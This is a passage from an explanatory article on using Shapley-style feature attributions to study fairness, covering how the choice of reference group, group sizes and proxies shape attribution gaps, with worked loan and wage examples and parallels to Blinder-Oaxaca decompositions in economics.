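The reverse is not true, because differences between groups can cancel. In one of their examples, the model adds two features. The first averages 2 in one group and −2 in the other, and the second does the opposite. The outputs have the same distribution in both groups, but with a shared reference, the two features' mean scores differ between the groups by +4 and −4.

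To test for equal treatment, Mougan and colleagues train a second classifier to guess a person's group from their scores. They measure its success by the probability that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, which is 50% if the scores contain no information about the group. In US census data, the classifier separated racial groups better using the scores from an income model than using the model's outputs. Education contributed strongly to the separation, and weekly working hours less so.

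However, "equal treatment" is a misleading name for this standard. The bank's linear model applies the same formula to everybody, but it fails the standard because city and rural applicants have different incomes.

Comparing features one at a time can also miss a difference between groups completely. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) gives the example of a model that subtracts one yes-or-no feature from another. Across both groups combined, each feature is 1 for half the people, independently of the other. In group A the two values always match, and in group B they always differ. The model therefore outputs 0 for everyone in group A and 1 or −1 for everyone in group B. But each feature's scores have the same distribution in both groups, so the histograms are identical and the difference bars are zero.

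The second classifier can detect this only if it uses interactions between scores. In their main experiments, Mougan and colleagues used logistic regression, which adds up weighted scores. In this example, no weighted sum would separate the groups better than chance.

### Unfairness as a difference between Shapley values

*Shapley meets Rawls* (Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard, 2026) uses Shapley values both to define unfairness and to explain it. It treats men and women as two players who jointly produce a measure of the model's performance. In the paper's example, the model predicts whether a person earns more than \$50,000. The measure is the true positive rate (the share of actual high earners that the model identifies) divided by the 50% expected from a random classifier.

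Write $v(M)$ for this measure among men, $v(W)$ among women, and $v(MW)$ among everybody, with a value of 0 for an empty group. Averaging over the two orders gives

$$\phi_M = \tfrac12 v(M) + \tfrac12\big[v(MW) - v(W)\big], \qquad \phi_W = \tfrac12 v(W) + \tfrac12\big[v(MW) - v(M)\big]$$

Subtracting the women's Shapley value from the men's leaves $v(M) - v(W)$, so the two values are equal exactly when the true positive rates are equal. This is one case of the paper's main theorem. This first step restates the ordinary gap between the groups. In the example, the values are 1.047 for men and 0.565 for women, and the difference of 0.482 corresponds to a gap of 24 percentage points.

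The second step divides each group's value among the features, and is more informative.

| Feature | Men | Women | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | +0.424 | −0.006 | +0.430 (0.366 to 0.493) |
| Weekly hours | +0.257 | −0.023 | +0.281 (0.217 to 0.344) |
| Education | +0.181 | +0.114 | +0.067 (−0.035 to 0.169) |
| Marital status | +0.185 | +0.481 | −0.296 (−0.439 to −0.152) |

The paper's abstract lists marital status among the features that generate unfairness. But the difference for marital status is negative, so it narrows the gap that favours men. This is consistent with the introduction, which states that removing marital status would widen the gap.

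Amri-Jouidel and colleagues then adjusted the model's predictions to equalise its error rates. The difference between the groups fell to 0.047, which is not statistically significant, and the differences for the individual features also shrank, but the overall true positive rate fell from about 81% to 68%. A chart of differences would show that the groups became more equal but not that the true positive rate fell.

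*Explainability for fair machine learning* (2020) uses a more direct method, which gives outputs a positive sign in one group and a negative sign in the other, and weights them to adjust for group size. The Shapley values of these signed, weighted outputs add up to the gap between the groups' mean outputs. The method can also restrict the comparison to people who are alike on chosen variables, such as men and women who apply for the same size of loan.

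### Do different scores mean different error rates?

The scores explain a model's outputs, so a difference in scores between groups does not show whether the model makes more mistakes for one of them. Wang, Vivas-Valencia and colleagues (2026) compared both scores and mistakes between groups in *Toward Fairness in Machine Learning Models for Predicting Treatment Retention*. They used data on 366,825 episodes of outpatient treatment for opioid addiction in the United States to predict which patients would drop out early. In histograms of the scores from their best model, race mostly raised the predicted risk for Black patients and lowered it for White patients.

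Black patients did drop out more often, in 60% of episodes compared with 53% for White patients, so a difference in scores could partly reflect a real difference in outcomes. But among patients who did not drop out early, the share wrongly flagged by the model was about 27 percentage points higher for Black patients. The Black patients it wrongly flagged were also older and more often unemployed than their White counterparts, so features other than race may have contributed to the gap. When Wang and colleagues reweighted the training data to balance race and outcome, the gap fell to about 3 points.

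Similar attributions do not guarantee similar accuracy either. *Beyond Predictive Fairness* (2026) compared heatmaps from a model that screens eye images for diabetic retinopathy. The study's consistency score between ethnic groups was 0.89 to 0.92 with one attribution method and 0.85 to 0.88 with another, although the model's performance varied much more between groups. The comparison used only images the model classified correctly, so it could not show whether the maps differed when the model made mistakes. Consistency within each group was much lower, at 0.43 to 0.57, which suggests that the group comparison hid a lot of variation between patients.

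## Does zero mean the same for every subgroup?

When a bank explains all its applicants against all its applicants, each feature's signed scores average to zero, because every pair of people cancels out. If the applicants belong to two groups, A and B, the groups' mean scores must also cancel once we weight them by group size:

$$p_A\,\bar\phi_A + p_B\,\bar\phi_B = 0$$

Here $p_A$ is A's share of the applicants and $\bar\phi_A$ is its mean score. If B's mean score is higher than A's by $d$, then A's mean is $-p_B d$ and B's is $p_A d$. Each mean's distance from zero is $d$ times the other group's share, so the smaller group's mean is always farther from zero.

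Suppose group A earns 60,000 on average and group B earns 65,000. The loan model adds 2 points for every 10,000 of income, so B's mean income score is 1 point higher than A's. The table shows how the reference affects the two means.

| Reference | A's mean score | B's mean score | B minus A |
|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants, 90% from A | −0.1 | +0.9 | 1 |
| All applicants, half from each group | −0.5 | +0.5 | 1 |
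| Group A | 0 | +1 | 1 |
| Group B | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| Each applicant's own group | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The group each applicant is not in | −1 | +1 | 2 |

### Pooled data put zero near the majority

If 90% of applicants are from A, the average income is 60,500, so an income score of zero means roughly "typical for A". A member of B who earns 62,000 is below B's average but still scores +0.3. If the groups were the same size, the average would be 62,500 and the same person would score −0.1, even though neither the model nor anyone's income had changed. B's mean income score could therefore fall from one year to the next just because a bank attracted more applicants from B.

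Group size also affects how important a feature looks. Suppose a model adds 1 point to the rating of everyone in B. If 90% of the data comes from A, every member of A scores −0.1 for group membership and every member of B scores +0.9. A chart of mean absolute scores would make membership look nine times as important for B, although switching groups would change anyone's rating by 1 point. Similarly, White defendants in the COMPAS study had mean race scores farther from zero than Black defendants did, only because the data contained fewer White defendants.

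An analyst can give the groups equal weight, which puts zero halfway between their means. But then the reference output is no longer the average rating, so the scores don't explain how an applicant differs from the average applicant.

### Comparing people with their own group

If we compare each applicant only with their own group, every feature's mean score is zero in both groups, whatever model we use. The gap between the groups then appears only in their reference outputs, which most charts of many cases leave out.

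If we compare each person only with members of their own group, group membership itself scores exactly 0 for everyone, because each person has the same membership as all their references. In Merrick and Taly's hiring model, which recommends every man and no woman, sex would then score 0 for every applicant.

Own-group references can also make a model seem to treat identical people differently. In the earlier loan example, city applicants average 70,000 in income and 2.5 late payments, while rural applicants average 50,000 and 1.5. Suppose one applicant from each group earns 60,000 and has two late payments.

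| | City applicant | Rural applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Reference output (own group) | 6.5 | 5.5 |
| Score for income | −2 | +2 |
| Score for late payments | +1.5 | −1.5 |
| Rating | 6 | 6 |

The model uses the same formula for both applicants and gives them the same rating, but all their scores have opposite signs. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* describes a similar pair of hypothetical borrowers, who differ only in their group and both get loans. In the explanations, debt counts more heavily against one borrower, and income counts more heavily in favour of the other. The survey describes this as a sign that the model is biased in how it reaches its decisions. A reader should check that both explanations use the same reference before drawing that conclusion.

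*Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) recommends a shared reference because separate references leave an extra term when we subtract one person's Integrated Gradients scores from another's. This term comes from the difference between the groups, and it cancels when the reference is shared.

Comparing each group with the *other* group causes a different problem, because subtracting the groups' means then counts the gap twice. A's mean of −1 and B's mean of +1 describe the same difference in opposite directions, so subtracting them gives 2 when the gap is 1. *FairSHAP* (2025), a method that modifies training data to make models fairer, compares each group with the other in turn. Such scores can still show how one group differs from the other.

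### When the gap depends on a shared reference

In an additive model, changing a shared reference moves everybody's score for a feature by the same amount, so the gap between groups stays the same. When features interact, the gap can change.

Take the investor's profit, the number of shares $x_1$ times the price change $x_2$. The score for shares is $(x_1 - r_1)(x_2 + r_2)/2$. If we multiply this out and subtract group A's mean from group B's, the gap is

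$$\tfrac12\big[\Delta(x_1x_2) + r_2\,\Delta x_1 - r_1\,\Delta x_2\big]$$

where $\Delta$ means B's average minus A's. The reference values $r_1$ and $r_2$ remain in the formula, so the gap can depend on them whenever the groups differ in their average holdings or price changes.

Suppose everyone in A holds one share, everyone in B holds two, and the price rises by 1 for all of them.

| Reference (shares, price change) | Gap in score for shares | Gap in score for price change | Gap in profit |
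|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | +0.5 | +0.5 | 1 |
| (0, −3) | −1 | +2 | 1 |

B's extra shares widen the gap in profit under one reference and narrow it under the other, which is possible because completeness fixes only the total. The price change is the same for both groups, but it also contributes to the gap because a price rise is worth more to people with more shares.

With background data, $r_1$ and $r_2$ in the gap formula become averages over that data, so group sizes can change both the gap between groups and the position of zero.

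### Matching the reference to the question

None of these references is wrong, but each suits a different question.

| Question | Reference |
|---|---|
| Why does this person's output differ from the overall average? | Everybody |
| Why do outputs in B differ from those in A? | Group A, for both groups |
| Why does this person's output differ from others in their group? | Their own group |
| Why did the bank reject this person? | Accepted applicants, from both groups |

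An own-group reference suits a doctor who wants to know why a model predicts a higher risk for one child than for other children of the same age. It cannot explain why the model predicts higher risks for older children, because it removes the effect of age.

The choice of comparison group can also depend on what happened to the person afterwards. *Do not explain without context* (2021) examines a borrower who defaulted although the model's prediction was close to the median. It compares the borrower with all customers, with those who repaid and with those who defaulted, and the features' importance changes with the group. The article argues for the comparison with other defaulters, which can help explain why the model failed to predict the default.

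### The same problem in economics

Economists have faced a similar problem since 1973, when Alan Blinder and Ronald Oaxaca popularised a way to split a gap between two groups' average outcomes. Researchers often apply it to wage gaps by sex or race (Jann, 2008, *The Blinder–Oaxaca decomposition for linear regression models*). The method fits a separate linear regression to each group. The "explained" part of the gap comes from differences in characteristics such as experience, and the "unexplained" part from differences in how the two regressions turn those characteristics into wages.

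Suppose men average 10 years of experience and earn 10 + 2 × experience, while women average 8 years and earn 12 + 1 × experience. Men's average wage is then 30 and women's is 20. If men are the reference group, we value their two extra years at the men's rate, so experience explains 2 × 2 = 4 of the gap and leaves 6 unexplained. If women are the reference group, we use the women's rate, so experience explains 2 × 1 = 2 and leaves 8 unexplained.

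The loan model avoids this problem because it has one formula for everybody, which leaves no unexplained part. The bank's four-point income gap between city and rural applicants is an explained part.

The choice of reference group can reverse the sign of an attribution. *Do covariates explain why these groups differ?* (Quintero, Shreekumar and colleagues, 2026) compares death rates among men and women in intensive care. In one subset, defined by heart rate, men's death rate was 3.5 percentage points higher than women's. With women as the reference, differences in age, vital signs and type of unit explained +2.1 points of this gap. With men as the reference, they explained −0.7 points. The sign changed because several measurements, including heart rate, were associated with higher mortality among women but lower among men.

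The researchers repeated the analysis on 139 subsets of the patients, using five kinds of model. The explained or unexplained part changed sign in 27 subsets with linear regression and in 76 with TabPFN, a large pretrained model for tables, so a more flexible model did not solve the problem.

But most of these reversals are weak evidence of a real contradiction. Only 2 of the 27 and 19 of the 76 were statistically significant at the 5% level, even though Quintero and colleagues call a reversal significant if only one of the two estimates is distinguishable from zero. In the heart-rate example, the estimate of −0.7 had a standard error of 1.1, so the true value could easily be zero or slightly positive. The subsets also overlap, and 100 of them are random samples of the same patients.

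One proposed remedy replaces the two groups' rates with a pooled rate, but analysts then have to decide how to pool them. Another averages the two answers, as Shapley values do. If we put both wage formulas into one model with sex as a feature and compare the average man with the average woman, experience scores 3, halfway between 2 and 4. Quintero and colleagues object that an average near zero can come from two small effects or from two large effects with opposite signs. They recommend reporting the results for both reference groups.

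Many researchers fit one regression to everybody and use the coefficient for group membership as their estimate of the gap. This estimate also depends on group sizes. *Average Gaps and Oaxaca–Blinder Decompositions* shows that it is close to the disadvantaged group's average loss if that group is small, and close to the other group's average gain if the disadvantaged group is the majority. In the wage example, the coefficient would be near 6 if few of the workers were women and near 8 if almost all were.

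### Which category counts as zero?

Categorical variables such as industry add another choice of reference. A regression usually leaves out one category and measures the others against it. Suppose half of women work in offices and half in factories, and wages are as follows.

| | Men | Women | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offices | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| Factories | 26 | 20 | 6 |

With women's mix of jobs, the average unexplained gap is 4. If offices are the omitted category in the regression, the starting point is the office gap of 2, and industry contributes +2. If factories are the omitted category, the starting point is the factory gap of 6, and industry contributes −2. The choice of omitted category therefore changes the sign of industry's contribution, even though the wages are the same.

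*A Simple Solution to the Identification Problem in Detailed Wage Decompositions* (Yun, 2003) proposes "normalized" regressions, which measure each category against the average of all the categories, so the results do not depend on which category is omitted. In this example, the starting point becomes the average gap of 4, so industry contributes 0. Yun later extended the method to nonlinear models.

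But the average category is also a choice. If 60% of workers are in offices and we weight the categories by their share of workers, the starting point is 3.6 and industry contributes +0.4. An omitted category that readers understand, such as people who finished high school but not college, may be more useful than an average that changes with the sample.

### Does a zero for a protected attribute mean the model is fair?

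Laws and fairness rules often forbid decisions based on protected attributes such as race or sex. Such an attribute can score zero even when the groups' average ratings differ. Suppose the bank records whether each applicant lives in a city and the loan model ignores this. Location scores 0 for everyone, but city applicants' mean rating is still 1 point higher because their incomes and late payments differ.

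A proxy is a feature that carries information about a protected attribute. *Measuring Implicit Bias Using SHAP Feature Importance and Fuzzy Cognitive Maps* (Grau, Nápoles and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of redlining, in which lenders treat people from minority neighbourhoods less favourably. A model that uses neighbourhood can discriminate by race even if race is not an input. Ferrara therefore argues in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) that removing protected attributes from the data does not ensure equal treatment.

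An experiment in *Explainability for fair machine learning* shows how little a zero can mean. A model that predicted whether people earned more than \$50,000 had a gap of 0.193 between the average outputs for men and women. The researchers retrained it with a penalty for relying on sex, until sex had no effect on the output and scored 0. The gap fell only to 0.184, and the two models made the same prediction for over 98% of test cases. The contributions of marital status and relationship rose instead. (Relationship is a good proxy because its values include "husband" and "wife".)

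By contrast, when the researchers corrected the original model to reduce the gap, sex and relationship almost exactly offset the effects of marital status and other features. A model can therefore use sex to make its average outputs more equal, so a nonzero score for sex does not prove that the model favours one group.

Mougan and colleagues prove that in a linear model with independent features, zero scores for a protected attribute guarantee that outputs have the same distribution in every group. But if all the features are independent, none of them can be a proxy for the protected attribute, so the proof doesn't cover cases where proxies are a problem.

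Grau and colleagues try to account for proxies by spreading importance between features. They link each pair of features by the strength of their association, start each feature with its SHAP importance, and repeatedly pass importance along the links. A protected attribute can then get a high value through its associations even if its own SHAP importance is low. However, the links ignore the direction of each association, so the final values cannot show which group is worse off. These values also measure associations in the data, which can exist even if the model's outputs are the same for both groups.

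### What has to be irrelevant?

"The model should not depend on race" can mean several things. Raskutti and colleagues match common fairness criteria to different notions of irrelevance. The last column of the table is for a model whose formula ignores the protected attribute, so the attribute's interventional score is always 0.

| Criterion | What it requires | Does ignoring the attribute guarantee it? |
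|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Outputs have the same distribution in every group | No, because of proxies |
| Equalized odds | The same, among people with the same true outcome | No, because of proxies |
| Individual fairness | Changing only the attribute does not change the output | Yes |
| Counterfactual fairness | Changing the attribute and everything it affects does not change the outputs | No, if it affects features the model uses |
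| Proxy fairness | A feature says nothing more about the attribute once the other features are known | No, because this concerns the data |

A zero score fits individual fairness best, at least in the narrow form that Raskutti and colleagues define by the slope of the output with respect to the protected attribute. Sex and race usually have only a few recorded values, so it makes more sense to switch the value and run the model again than to compute a slope. Individual fairness usually has a broader meaning, which requires similar people to get similar outputs even if they also differ slightly in other ways.

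The definition of proxy fairness can miss obvious proxies. Suppose a bank records each applicant's postcode and neighbourhood name, and each determines the other. Neither adds information about race once the other is known, so both satisfy the definition, even if each predicts race well on its own.

A model can also meet one fairness criterion while failing another. The corrected income model moved closer to demographic parity by reducing the gap between men and women. It did this partly by using sex, so two people who differ only in sex can get different outputs, which violates individual fairness. The retrained model, in which sex scored 0, met individual fairness in the narrow sense but barely reduced the gap.
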